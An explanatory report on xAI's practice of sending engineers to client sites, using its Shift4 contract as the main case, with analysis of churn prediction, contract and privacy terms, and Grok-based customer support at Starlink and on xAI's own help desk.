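# How xAI Sends Engineers to Win Corporate Clients from OpenAI and Anthropic

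## xAI's business products and the engineers it sends to clients

xAI is Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company and the maker of Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. In early 2026 it was sending engineers into the offices of prospective corporate clients to take business from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sends Engineers to Client Sites to Win Business from OpenAI* (2026), published on 20 March. The visits helped it win Shift4, a payments company that planned to phase out ChatGPT for Grok and keep Claude for coding.

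That sale may have had other causes besides the visits. Shift4's founder, Jared Isaacman, is an ally of Musk's. The company's chief executive said xAI stood out because of the data it could gather from X, Musk's social network, according to a Bloomberg article quoted by Techzine, a European trade site. Grok may also simply have been good at the job. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of what xAI sells and what its engineers do at a client's offices.

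### Owners, names and early customers

Musk started xAI in 2023 and merged it with X in March 2025. On 2 February 2026, less than seven weeks before the Bloomberg report, he announced that SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, had bought xAI. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and that xAI's investors would get 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each share they held. *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026) reported that one aim was to put data centres in space.

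On 6 July 2026, a month after SpaceX's shares began trading, xAI announced on X that it was now SpaceXAI (Gizmodo, 2026). On 4 October Musk agreed, in a reply on X, to change the name again, to SpaceXSI. He was following President Trump's push to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). By the end of that month the seller in the company's standard business contract was SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. The business is the same under every name, and it won Shift4 as xAI.

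For much of its first three years, xAI's customers were mainly Musk's other companies and government agencies, according to Techzine, which cites Bloomberg. xAI helped automate customer support at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Musk controlled both xAI and Starlink when they began working together, and they have been parts of one company since February 2026. xAI also lists as a customer the US Department of War, which chose Grok for a set of AI tools open to 3 million military and civilian employees. Sales to these two groups are weak evidence of how Grok fares when an ordinary company compares suppliers.

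### What a business buys

The simplest purchase is a seat, which gives one employee a login to the Grok chatbot for a monthly fee. A company can also pay to use the API, which lets its own software send text to a Grok model and get an answer back. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the standard contract for business clients as of 27 October 2026, allow a client to build the API into a product for its own customers, but not to pass on access to Grok without such a product.

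An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. For example, it might look up a customer's record, work out a refund and then correct the record. By mid-2026 SpaceXAI was advertising voice agents that handle routine customer questions and pass harder ones to a person. It also offered connectors that let Grok read and change records in outside programs such as Salesforce and HubSpot, which companies use to keep track of customers.

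xAI also sells custom software, which engineers write for one client around the model and the client's own data. Engineers on site mostly produce this kind of software, and it is the hardest product for a client to replace. A company can give its staff a different chatbot as soon as the old licenses expire, but if a program draws on the company's databases every day, someone has to rebuild and retest it before the company can change supplier.

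xAI came late to selling seats to companies. It announced two plans on 30 December 2025, in xAI's *Introducing Grok Business and Grok Enterprise* (2025), although Techzine's later coverage puts the launch in January. Grok Business costs $30 per seat per month, and a small or medium-sized team can sign up online without talking to anyone. The team's manager gets a single bill, control over who has access, and figures on how much people use it. At launch Grok could search a company's Google Drive, showing each employee only the files that person could already open, and it linked its answers to the documents behind them. It could also search a large store of documents, such as the legal papers in a data room.

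Grok Enterprise has no public price. It adds single sign-on, which lets staff log in with their usual company account, and directory sync, which matches the list of Grok users to the company's staff list. By mid-2026 xAI was also listing "dedicated onboarding and ongoing support" for Enterprise clients but not for Business ones. This is the closest item on the price list to a visiting engineer, but it is quite different, since onboarding usually means helping people use a product that already exists.

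Data from X plays little part in this. xAI did not mention it in the launch announcement, and the mid-2026 product page describes it as an aid to writing marketing copy. A client that wanted to match posts from X against its own customer records would probably have needed someone to build a tool for that.

### Security and privacy

xAI stressed security at the launch. Enterprise clients can add Vault, which stores their data apart from the systems ordinary Grok users share and encrypts it with keys the clients control. Techzine thought Vault was the only really attractive part of an offer that otherwise matched the business versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

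xAI's best-known promise, never to train its models on a client's data, gave it no advantage over its rivals. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* has the same rule as a default for business customers, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also rule out training on customer content. xAI advertises "No training on it, ever", but the contract is a little less absolute. SpaceXSI's terms rule out training "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings".

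The same terms give xAI 30 days to delete what users type and what Grok answers, with exceptions for legal duties, safety investigations and any other period the client has agreed to. A client can instead choose zero data retention, under which xAI keeps the text only while Grok is processing it and deletes it when the answer is delivered or within an hour of finishing the request, whichever comes first. If the client doesn't choose this option, xAI may also create anonymised or aggregated data from the client's use and use it for any lawful purpose.

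Under one clause, clients agree not to knowingly submit personal data except through the zero-retention API. This is important for any company that wants to study its own customers. An employee who pastes a named customer's complaint into an ordinary chat window may put the client in breach, and the client is responsible for preventing that.

xAI was making these promises at an awkward time. VentureBeat's *Musk’s xAI launches Grok Business and Enterprise* set the new plans beside the outcry over the public version of Grok, which was producing altered images of people without their consent. A more direct test came in July 2026. A security researcher reported that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). xAI answered that it never kept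 code from clients with zero-retention agreements, and it promised to delete everything that users had uploaded up to then. Deletion only goes so far, because developers whose code contained passwords or access keys might still have to replace them. All this came four months after the Shift4 report, so it can't have affected that sale, but later clients had it in front of them.

### What a forward deployed engineer does

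A forward deployed engineer works for the supplier but is based inside the client's organisation, looking for problems worth solving and writing software to solve them. The job title comes from Palantir, an American data-analysis company founded in 2003 whose early customers were intelligence agencies. "Forward deployed" is a military phrase for forces stationed close to where they may have to fight. Intelligence analysts could not send secret data to a software company, and often could not describe their work to outsiders in enough detail for anyone to write a specification, so Palantir sent engineers to work alongside them. The company later used the same method with banks and manufacturers.

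The work usually follows the same order, though the stages overlap. Suppose an insurer's staff sort thousands of claims letters by hand every week.

The engineer first spends several days watching people work and asking which tasks take them so long, then chooses a problem to solve. A good choice is a task that costs the insurer a lot of money, has plenty of data, and can be measurably improved within weeks. Sorting letters meets these criteria. But an engineer from xAI also has an incentive to choose a task that Grok does well, or one where posts on X are useful.

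Next the engineer needs the data, which is often slow to get because the insurer's lawyers and security staff have to decide what an outsider may see. They might release a few months of letters with the names removed. Under SpaceXSI's terms as of October 2026, xAI's promise not to train on client data covers only what the client submits through Grok and the API, not files it hands over in other ways. The general confidentiality clause may still protect those files, but a careful insurer would have a ban on training with them written into its order.

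Once the engineer has some data, they build a prototype on site. They connect the model to the letters, write instructions for it, and make a rough screen that shows each letter with a suggested category. The claims staff can look at it the same week and point out, say, that the program keeps labeling complaints as new claims. The engineer fixes that and shows them again. Working on site helps most at this stage, because a correction that might take a month by email can take an afternoon.

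The next step is a pilot, a small trial with a time limit. A few clerks use the program on real letters while their colleagues work as before, and the insurer compares speed and errors. xAI gives no warranty of performance for anything it supplies free or on trial, so the insurer carries the risk of a bad result. If the insurer's staff already had ordinary ChatGPT seats, the pilot compares a general chatbot with a version of Grok that an engineer has spent weeks fitting to the task, so Grok could do better even if its underlying model is weaker.

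If the pilot goes well, xAI and the client sign a contract. xAI's standard term is one year, and it renews automatically unless one side gives 30 days' notice. The fees count as xAI's confidential information, and so does "performance information relating to the Services", which seems to stop a client from publishing its own test results without permission. Such terms partly explain why the public evidence on these deals comes largely from what executives tell reporters.

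At the handover, the last stage, the engineer documents the program, trains the insurer's staff to run it, and then leaves or starts on another problem at the insurer. Under the standard terms, the client owns what Grok produces, but xAI owns any intellectual property that xAI develops in connection with the agreement. That includes the program that sorts the insurer's letters, unless the insurer has negotiated different terms.

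Unlike a forward deployed engineer, a salesperson demonstrates a finished product and negotiates a price, and doesn't usually write code for a company that hasn't bought anything yet. Customer support handles faults after the purchase. Consulting is much closer, and people have long argued over whether Palantir was a software company or a consultancy with software attached. A consultant charges for the work itself and can, in principle, recommend anybody's product. A forward deployed engineer builds on the employer's product, and the employer hopes to reuse what the engineer learns so that, for example, a second insurer takes less work than the first. If each new client takes as much engineering time as the last, the supplier is running a consultancy.

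### How xAI took up the method

xAI was considering this approach almost a year before the Bloomberg report. A person briefed on its strategy told The Information, a technology news site, that the company was interested in a "Palantir-esque" business in which its engineers would work closely with customers to build specialised software. The same person said that xAI was recruiting senior executives with experience of selling AI applications to companies, and that it planned to use data from government agencies to build products it could sell back to government. The article dates from May 2025, since it refers to a conference "last month" that The Information held on 28 April. It rests on one anonymous source describing intentions, so it is decent evidence of what xAI wanted and none at all that the method worked.

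xAI then added sales staff in the second half of the year. The Information's *Why xAI Has an Uphill Battle Selling Grok to Businesses*, published by 15 December 2025, reported that the new corporate sales group had more than a dozen people after about six months of building. That is very small for a company that wanted customers around the world. The figure is for the sales group and doesn't show how many engineers xAI could spare for client visits.

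The group had some well-known clients by then, including Palantir and the bank Morgan Stanley, so Shift4 was not xAI's first corporate customer, though it was the first that reporters could tie to the on-site work. Two people who had worked for xAI told The Information that these clients were generally running small tests, each worth between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. Many other companies were holding back because xAI had so little experience selling to large businesses. Sending engineers is a reasonable way to address that doubt, since a client that has seen a program work on its own data has less need to rely on the supplier's track record.

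xAI's engineers began work at Shift4 in late 2025, at about the time that article appeared and around the launch of Grok Business. The contract came afterwards. Keegan, in *Corporate sales aren’t going well for xAI’s Grok*, drew a blunter lesson from The Information's reporting: sales to companies were going poorly unless the buyer had ties to Musk. Shift4, with Isaacman as its founder, is not an obvious exception.

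## Shift4 replaces ChatGPT with Grok and keeps Claude

Shift4 handles card payments for merchants, mainly restaurants, hotels and stadiums, and more recently luxury shops. It began in 1999 as a payment gateway, which is software that sends card payments from a shop's till to the companies that process them. It now handles over $200 billion in payments a year, according to StockStory's *Shift4 (NYSE:FOUR) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops 10.8%* (2026).

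Shift4 kept an average of 0.65% of the payments it processed in the second quarter of 2026, after card network fees, according to the August earnings call transcribed in StatementDog's *Shift4 Payments, Inc. (FOUR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). At that rate, a restaurant that takes $1 million a year on cards earns Shift4 about $6,500. Shift4 loses that income if the restaurant moves to a rival, so it has an obvious reason to want early warning that a customer may leave.

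Shift4 may also have trouble seeing which customers are leaving. It has bought several other companies, and it tries to move their customers onto its own products. On the August call, chief executive Taylor Lauber described moving merchants from Revel, one of those companies, to Shift4's own restaurant system. A restaurant that made that move might look like a lost customer in Revel's records. Shift4 gained another customer list in July 2025, when it bought Global Blue, a Swiss company that handles tax refunds for tourists. Nobody has reported that xAI's engineers combined these records, but a serious study of Shift4's customer departures would probably have to start there, and an engineer on site is much more useful for that work than a chatbot license.

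### The visit, the contract and the plan

From late 2025, xAI's team looked at how Shift4 could better assess the health of its customer base and why customers were leaving, according to Techzine. By 20 March 2026, the work had led to a contract worth several million dollars. Shift4 was using Grok every day for sentiment analysis, or sorting text by the attitude it expresses, such as complaint or praise.

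Techzine and Hwang, a reporter for the Korean site DigitalToday, both took these details from Bloomberg. The free opening of the article at Bloomberg Law covers only the plan to phase out ChatGPT, the decision to keep Claude and the role of the on-site work in the sale. It doesn't mention the size of the contract, the problems the engineers worked on or the daily use. Techzine and Hwang agree on all of these, but their agreement is little extra evidence because both relied on the same article. Hwang's English text also gives xAI's 2025 revenue as "about $5", where Techzine has about $500 million, so its exact wording isn't safe to rely on.

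Techzine used the heading "Grok Replaces ChatGPT at Shift4", but Bloomberg reported only that Shift4 "plans to phase out" ChatGPT. A phase-out can take months because staff have saved instructions and habits built around one chatbot, other software may be connected to it, and companies often wait for their licenses to run out instead of paying twice. Shift4 had clearly started using Grok by March, but Lauber described only a plan, so his statement doesn't establish whether the company had stopped using ChatGPT by then or by the end of the year.

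Shift4 kept Claude for coding and never intended to move all its AI work to xAI. Some of xAI's own staff also preferred Claude for coding, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026).

### Predicting which merchants will leave

Churn is the share of customers who leave in a given period. Companies usually study why past customers left to predict who will leave next. Neither Techzine nor Hwang reports that xAI built Shift4 a system for predicting churn, but sentiment analysis is a natural part of such a system, and churn prediction shows what the engineers' work could have been worth.

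The first decision is what counts as leaving, because a merchant can often just stop sending payments without telling Shift4. A long gap in payments doesn't always mean the merchant has left. Ski resorts go quiet in summer, and in 2026 some of the company's stadium customers closed for a couple of months to prepare for the World Cup, as Lauber told analysts in August. A rule that counted any merchant with no payments for 60 days as lost would have sent the sales team to win back customers who weren't leaving.

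Next the analyst picks a past date, say 1 January, and collects what the company knew about each merchant on that day, such as monthly payment totals, calls to the helpline, faulty terminals, recent fee increases and the time left on the contract. The analyst then records whether the merchant left during the following three months, and uses thousands of these cases to train a statistical model to find which patterns tended to come before a departure. The facts about each merchant must not include anything recorded after 1 January. If they include a helpline note from February reading "customer wants to cancel", the model will do very well in testing but be useless in practice, because by the time such a note exists the merchant has already decided.

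The analyst tests the model on a later period that was left out of its training data, then uses it to score current merchants. Staff call the merchants with the highest scores.

Older and much cheaper methods work well on tables of numbers, so the statistical part doesn't need Grok. A language model is useful for reading thousands of emails and helpline notes and labeling each one, for example as a complaint about fees or a report of a broken terminal. The statistical model can then use the labels as further facts about the merchant.

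In a hypothetical example, Shift4 scores 1,000 merchants, of whom 50 will leave in the next three months. The system flags 30 of those 50, but it also flags 95 merchants who will stay.

| | Will leave | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| No warning | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 warnings, 30 are right, or 24%. If staff rang 125 merchants at random, they would reach about six who were planning to leave, so the system makes their calls nearly five times as productive. It still misses 20 of the 50 departures.

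This pays only if the calls persuade enough merchants to stay. Suppose each call, with any repair or discount that follows, costs $200, and one in five departing merchants stays because of it. Shift4 would then keep six merchants. If each brings in $6,500 a year, Shift4 would gain $39,000 for the $25,000 it spent. If only one in ten stayed, it would lose money with the same predictions. The warnings are also useful only if they arrive before a restaurant has signed with a rival.

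### What posts on X could add

Techzine quoted Lauber as saying that "the social signals that they can gather from X itself" made xAI's platform "unique". Techzine's writer added that access to this data tipped the scales, and Hwang called it the decisive reason for the choice. Lauber may well have meant that, but in the quoted remark he called the platform unique without saying that the X data decided the sale.

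A useful post might appear weeks before a merchant's payments begin to fall, which would give Shift4 time to act. For example, a restaurant owner might complain that the card readers are down again, a hotel might announce that it is moving to a new payment system, or football fans might post about the queue at the stadium bar.

But the system has to connect each post to a merchant's account, which is harder than judging the post's tone. Fans will name the stadium, not Shift4, and they may be complaining about the number of bar staff rather than payments. Many restaurants share a name. A hotel chain's social media account usually belongs to a marketing team that has no say in who processes the cards.

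Posts on X would also miss many merchants. Among the first customers for Shift4's newest product were Farmacia Barcelona and the watchmakers Breitling and Swatch, according to MarketBeat's *Shift4 Payments Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). A pharmacist whose terminal fails is more likely to call the helpline than to post about it, and a watchmaker would probably contact its account manager. Choice Hotels renewed with Shift4 for five years in early 2026, so the contract's end date is a better guide to when it might leave than anything its guests post. Merchants who leave because of fees may never complain publicly.

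The gaps are probably widest where Shift4 most wants to grow. It hopes to sell payments to about 70,000 small and medium-sized merchants that already use Global Blue's tax refunds, many of them in Europe. X is probably more informative about American restaurants and stadiums, whose customers post a lot in English. Also, if staff call the merchants that the system flags, those with busy X accounts will get more help than quiet ones that are just as close to leaving.

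A fair test would run the system with and without the posts. In the invented example, the posts might help it catch 35 of the 50 departures instead of 30, but also raise the number of false warnings from 95 to 105. Of the 140 warnings, 25% would be right. Shift4 would keep seven merchants instead of six and, after paying for the extra calls, would be $3,500 a year better off for every 1,000 merchants. Most of the benefit would still come from Shift4's own records. The real figures could be much better or much worse, and neither company seems to have published any.

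### What the engineers would need to see

A project like this needs a good deal of private data. The engineers would want each merchant's payment totals over time, fees, contract dates and exchanges with the helpline. A rival could use this data to decide which merchants to approach and what prices to beat.

The engineers would not need card numbers, because monthly totals are enough to show that a merchant's business is declining. The card industry's security rules also restrict who may see the numbers. The engineers would have little reason to open the tax refund records either, which normally include travelers' passport details. Helpline notes are harder to share because they are full of names and phone numbers. A small merchant may also be a single person trading under their own name, in which case European privacy law can apply to the payment records too. Shift4 could replace names with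 codes before the engineers saw anything, but somebody would have to keep a key linking the codes to the names in order to match a restaurant to its posts on X.

Techzine and Hwang don't report what xAI's staff could see, whether the data stayed on Shift4's own computers, what happened to copies after the visit, or whether xAI may reuse the software for other payment companies. xAI's standard terms from October 2026 are little help, since they came months after the contract and a client spending millions can usually negotiate its own terms.

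### Why Shift4 chose xAI

The contract and the plan to drop ChatGPT both came after the on-site work, which suggests that the work helped win the deal. Lauber, Shift4's chief executive, confirmed that sequence to Bloomberg. He was in a position to know, but he was also explaining his own purchase. There is also no sign that OpenAI had engineers at Shift4 working on the same problem. xAI's tool, like the program in the insurer's pilot, may have competed only with ordinary ChatGPT seats.

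The a payments company can make little use of posts from X until someone matches them to its merchants, so the value of the data is hard to separate from the work of the engineers. The data is also less exclusive than Lauber's remark suggests. X sells outside developers access to its posts, so Shift4 could in principle have bought that access and used ChatGPT to analyze them. But xAI could offer the posts, the model and the people to connect them in one package. I suspect this convenience mattered more than the posts themselves, though only Shift4 could confirm it.

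Of the possible explanations for the switch, price has the least evidence for or against it. The reports don't include the contract's length or what Shift4 was paying OpenAI. Shift4 has a little over 700 salespeople, and a Grok Business seat for each of them at $30 a month would cost about $252,000 a year. A contract worth several million dollars must cover many more seats, several years, or heavy use of the API and custom software, so Shift4 doesn't seem to have been buying a cheap substitute. But if xAI didn't charge for the weeks its engineers spent at Shift4 before the contract, it gave the company a large discount that its list prices don't show.

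Shift4 also has ties to Musk through its founder, Jared Isaacman, who now heads NASA. Isaacman has flown to orbit twice in SpaceX capsules, on private missions that he commanded and helped pay for. But he was no longer running Shift4 when xAI's engineers arrived. Lauber was already chief executive when the company reported its results for the September 2025 quarter, according to Digital Transactions' *‘We Are Just Beginning’ Says Shift4’s CEO*.

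Isaacman could still have a lot of influence over Shift4 through his shares, depending on how many he has kept. Older figures for his stake may mislead because by May 2026 Shift4 had completed what Quartr's *Shift4 Payments (FOUR) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) calls the "Up-C Collapse". In an Up-C, the founder typically holds part of the business through a separate company underneath the listed one, often with extra votes. A collapse combines these holdings into a single structure. Readers can check his current stake in Shift4's annual proxy statement, because listed companies in the United States must name their largest shareholders every year.

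Two other links would matter as much. If Shift4 held shares in SpaceX, it would have owned part of its supplier from February 2026, when SpaceX bought xAI. If it processed payments for Starlink, it would also have had a reason to please SpaceX as a customer. Techzine and Hwang mention neither possibility, but both were writing short summaries of another outlet's story, so the omission isn't evidence against either link.

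Shift4's decision to keep Claude counts against the idea that friendship decided everything. A company buying Grok as a favor to Musk could have moved its programmers to Grok as well, and Shift4 evidently judged coding on its merits. But the decision also fits a pattern, since other firms with links to Musk's businesses, including Apollo and Morgan Stanley, were using Grok alongside rival products, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Races to Get Wall Street Firms to Use Grok Chatbot* (2026). Such ties may matter most early on, because letting a supplier's engineers study customer records takes trust, and xAI had little history with large companies to earn it. It is quite possible that the connection to Musk got the engineers access to Shift4 and that their work then won the contract. A client with no such connection would be a much better test of the method.

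### What Shift4 has reported since

In March, Lauber said Shift4 was going live in 15 countries in the next three months, or by about 20 June, and that "we couldn't expand without the AI tools". The launch schedule was the only claim he made that month that outsiders could check.

He was probably talking about Shift4 One, a device that takes payments, lets foreign visitors pay in their own currency and handles their tax refunds. On 7 May he told analysts that it was in seven countries and on track for 15 by the end of the year, according to MarketBeat's transcript. By 6 August it was in 12, according to StatementDog. If this was the expansion he meant, Shift4 clearly missed the three-month date but was still on course for its year-end target. He may have meant something broader, since Shift4 also introduced its restaurant system in Spain and Australia during the second quarter and already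 did business of some kind in more than 75 countries.

Lauber gave a better idea of what "the AI tools" were for on the May call, when an analyst asked how Shift4 used AI. He talked about entering new markets, where the company has to add thousands of small merchants a month. He said AI helped it set up customer support, marketing and sales for each country much faster. He also described lawyers and human resources staff learning to use it, and admitted that Shift4 had by no means "got the roadmap figured out". He didn't name any AI supplier in that answer, and none of the uses he described depends on posts from X.

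There seems to be no published result on churn, the problem that xAI's engineers came to work on. Lauber's prepared remarks in May and August mention neither xAI nor Grok and give no figure for churn. The closest he came was in August, when he said that Shift4 had added "AI-powered propensity models" to its tax refund business. Propensity models estimate how likely someone is to do a particular thing, so they are closely related to churn prediction, but he linked these models to processing more refunds and didn't say who had built them.

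Shift4's growth figures don't show whether churn has fallen. In May Lauber said that the number of restaurants actively using Shift4's own system had risen by over 40% in a year. That number is net of lost customers, so it could rise quickly even while churn was getting worse, and it would also rise when restaurants moved over from products Shift4 had bought. Revenue is even less useful. It grew 12.1% in the third quarter, to $1.32 billion, according to StockStory's *Shift4 (NYSE:FOUR) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations, stock drops 10.5%* (2026). Growth had been 34% in the previous quarter, but that figure was inflated by the purchase of Global Blue, which Shift4 did not yet own in the second quarter of 2025. Conflict in the Middle East was also keeping some of the tourists who claim tax refunds away from Europe. Swings of that size would hide the effect of keeping a few hundred restaurants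 by calling them in time.

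## Automating customer support at Starlink and xAI

Techzine's *xAI sends engineers to companies in competition with OpenAI* mentions that xAI had helped automate customer service at Starlink before it took on a similar project at Shift4. Support automation is an obvious thing to sell, because most large companies have a support desk and already track its tickets and costs. It also needs little or nothing from X, so a client who buys Grok for support is probably buying it for reasons other than its connection to X.

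xAI has published much more about Starlink, and about its own support desk, than about Shift4. The catch is that both belong to Musk.

### From text chat to the telephone

Starlink was using xAI's API for customer service by the end of 2024, according to *xAI Integrated with Tesla and SpaceX* by the investor research site Sacra. Tesla North's *SpaceX's Starlink Rolls Out Grok AI Chatbot for Customer Support* (2025) reported that Starlink's text chatbot openly ran on Grok by September 2025, when Starlink had just passed seven million users. The chatbot started in the mobile app and later reached the website, where it answered only questions about Starlink, according to Digital Watch's *Starlink adds Grok AI chatbot to improve customer support*.

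The phone line launched in April 2026, a few weeks after the Bloomberg report on xAI's engineers, so the earlier work that Techzine mentioned was probably the text system. Callers now reach the AI immediately. Previously, they had to verify a phone number linked to their account, according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support*.

### What happens on a call

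A language model needs tools to look up an order or ship a satellite dish. Engineers give it these tools, which are small programs that each do one thing in the company's systems, and describe when to use each one. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The company's software carries out the request and sends the result back to the model. Starlink's phone agent had 28 tools at launch, according to xAI's *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026).

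Suppose a caller's internet went down after a storm. The agent asks what happened, finds the account and runs a diagnostic on the equipment. If the result suggests a loose cable, the agent can talk the caller through the repair. If the dish is broken, it looks up replacement options, confirms the address on file and ships a new dish, as xAI's *How Starlink handles 20,000 calls a day on Grok Voice* (2026) describes.

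Addresses are easy to get wrong over the phone. If a new customer corrects a street name mid-sentence, the agent sends the corrected version to an address lookup tool and reads the result back before going on. The text chatbot avoids this problem, but it still needs tools to do more than answer questions.

A caller who wants to speak to a person can book a callback by giving the agent a time and time zone. When someone tested this with a service complaint, a staff member followed up within minutes, according to Tech Newsday.

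Much of a visiting engineer's work for an outside client would go into the agent's tools. Anyone can rent the voice model through the API, but somebody has to connect it to the client's order system, decide which customers qualify for a free replacement, and work out what the agent should do when the diagnostic test fails. In July 2026 xAI launched a Voice Agent Builder that it says can produce an agent in under two minutes without any code. In *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, Peers described it as a product for small businesses. An agent built that quickly could probably tell callers when a shop opens, but one that sends them expensive hardware would need more work.

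### Starlink's results

xAI's figures for the phone line have moved around a good deal. The October figures below come from 杨 (2026), in *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0*, a Chinese report on the launch of xAI's latest voice model.

| 2026 | Calls a day | Handled without a person | Sales calls that end in an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Not given | 70% of support inquiries | 20% |
| August | 15,000 or about 20,000 on weekdays | 60% or about 70% | About 24.5% in English |
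| October | 20,000 | About 70% | About 25% |

Both sets of August figures come from the same page, with the lower numbers in the headline box and the higher ones in the text below it. At 20,000 calls on each weekday and 10,000 on each weekend day, Starlink gets about 120,000 calls a week. Staff have to handle 36,000 of them if the agent handles 70%, and 48,000 if it handles 60%.

A few days later the company posted on X that Grok was being used to "resolve over 15,000" calls a day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale* (2026). That would be at least 75% of 20,000 calls, higher than either rate on the August page. Perhaps 15,000 was the number of calls the agent answered, including those it didn't resolve.

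A call can also be contained without being resolved. Containment, the term xAI used in August, usually means the share of calls that never reach a member of staff. A customer who gives up and hangs up can count as contained, as can one who follows the AI agent's advice, finds that it doesn't work and calls again the next day. xAI's headline figures for Starlink don't include a rate of false resolutions, meaning cases that the system wrongly treats as solved. Future AGI, which sells software for testing AI agents, recommends reading that rate alongside the containment rate.

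According to Webull, xAI compared a new voice model with the old one on Starlink's phone line in July and reported "a significant increase" in both sales and containment, the share of calls handled without a person. Sales conversion rose between April and October, but containment was about 70% in both months. The July gain in containment may have been small, the calls may have become harder, or xAI may have changed what it counted as contained.

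The evidence for the quality of the voice model itself is better. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave Grok Voice 3.0 a score of 86.9 on its index of speech models, against 83.2 for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 and 82.6 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026). On τ-Voice, a test of support calls with accents, background noise and interruptions, it scored 71.6%, about the same as OpenAI's model but with 40% less delay. A company could reasonably choose Grok for its phone line on these results alone, but they date from October, so they don't explain why anyone bought Grok in March.

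### Grok Bot on xAI's own support desk

xAI's own support desk uses a different product. Grok Bot, which launched in August 2026, is an AI agent with its own computer in the cloud. It signs into apps and websites and uses them much as an employee would, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026). This can save engineers from writing a separate tool for every action. McAteer (2026), in *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, describes signing into the support program Freshdesk with a work account and setting up a bot that checked for new tickets every 15 minutes. If clients can do that for themselves, they have less need of a visiting engineer, at least for simple jobs.

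The support desk's workload rose suddenly in August. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, joined xAI on 14 August, and the two companies began combining their support teams while Grok Bot was bringing in new users. SpaceXSI (2026) published an account of the team's work on 22 September.

The team first connected Grok Bot to Plain, which holds customers' tickets, and Linear, which tracks bugs and other issues. Grok Bot had to treat each ticket as its own responsibility, but it could write only internal notes. A person also had to approve any action that changed something, such as closing a ticket. Staff could then check whether the bot had understood the problem and proposed a sensible next step, without risking a bad reply to a customer.

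Once the results became more reliable, the team added traces and evaluations to every run before giving the bot wider autonomy. A trace records each step the bot took, and an evaluation scores the result, for example on whether the bot found the right cause. If Grok Bot wrongly refuses a refund, the evaluation catches the mistake, and the trace might show that the bot opened the right account but read last year's refund policy. The team can then remove the old policy instead of rewriting the bot's instructions. Salesforce had a similar problem with its support agent, which used outdated release notes to answer a question about a recent update.

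Other companies use much the same method. *Earning the Right to Act* describes an agent at LegalZoom that drafts corrections to customer records for a support engineer to approve or reject. Support staff at OpenAI flag good and bad answers, which become tests that run continuously. The staged rollout is good practice, but it isn't a reason to choose xAI over a rival.

People were still approving some of the work in September. *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) describes an incident on the 18th in which Grok Bot cleared 204 tickets in about 10 minutes while a support engineer reviewed and approved the batch. That is about three seconds per ticket, so the engineer can't have read each one closely. This is probably fine when the customers all have the same fault, but anyone with a different problem would get the wrong answer.

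SpaceXSI reported that tickets rose by 175% and that it hired nobody to deal with them, though it "might have hired 200 additional people otherwise". The 200 is a guess, and the account appeared less than six weeks after Cursor joined. A support desk can also get through a busy month without hiring by letting customers wait longer, so the lack of new staff means little without figures for waiting times and customer satisfaction.

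### What 100,000 tickets would cost

According to SpaceXSI, Grok Bot can resolve a ticket for as little as $0.20 to $0.30, while traditional AI support tools cost $1 to $4 per resolution. At those rates, 100,000 tickets would cost $20,000 to $30,000 with Grok Bot and $100,000 to $400,000 with the other tools, a saving of at least $70,000.

But the low figure is what xAI achieved at best, after some optimization, and the comparison covers only the price of the software. It leaves out the engineers who set the system up, the people who check its work and the cost of tickets it closes wrongly. Some invented but plausible numbers show how much these could matter:

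- **Setup:** two engineers work for three months, at $25,000 each per month. This costs $150,000, or $1.50 per ticket.
- **Review:** a person earning $30 an hour spends one minute approving each ticket. This costs $50,000.
- **Mistakes:** the bot wrongly closes 3% of tickets, and each takes $10 of staff time to put right. This costs $30,000.

These come to $230,000, roughly eight to twelve times the price of the software. The other tools also need setup and checking, so Grok Bot could still be cheaper overall. But a client could easily lose the $70,000 saving if Grok Bot took more engineering time or made more mistakes. Spread over a million tickets, the same setup would cost only 15 cents per ticket, which is one reason to send engineers to large clients and let small ones set up their own bots.

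Phone calls cost more than the figures for Grok Bot suggest. Grok Voice 3.0 costs $0.08 a minute through the API, so 100,000 ten-minute calls would cost $80,000 before any extras.

The price of Grok Bot may not last either. On 1 November Musk told a user whose allowance had run out four days early that the cost of serving it "was unsustainably high relative to revenue" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). Each ticket uses $0.20 to $0.30 of a customer's plan, but xAI may be spending more than that to provide it. A client that cut its support staff because of this price would be in trouble if xAI raised it or reduced the allowances.

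### How much this tells an outside client

Starlink is in some ways a serious test of automated support. Many of its callers are older people in rural areas, call audio is often poor, and a wrong diagnosis can lead the company to ship an expensive dish to someone who doesn't need it. SpaceX would also lose customers if the phone line were useless. Basenor's *Grok Voice Is Now Running Starlink's Customer Support* argues that a 70% resolution rate at Starlink would make a credible pitch to any company with a large call centre.

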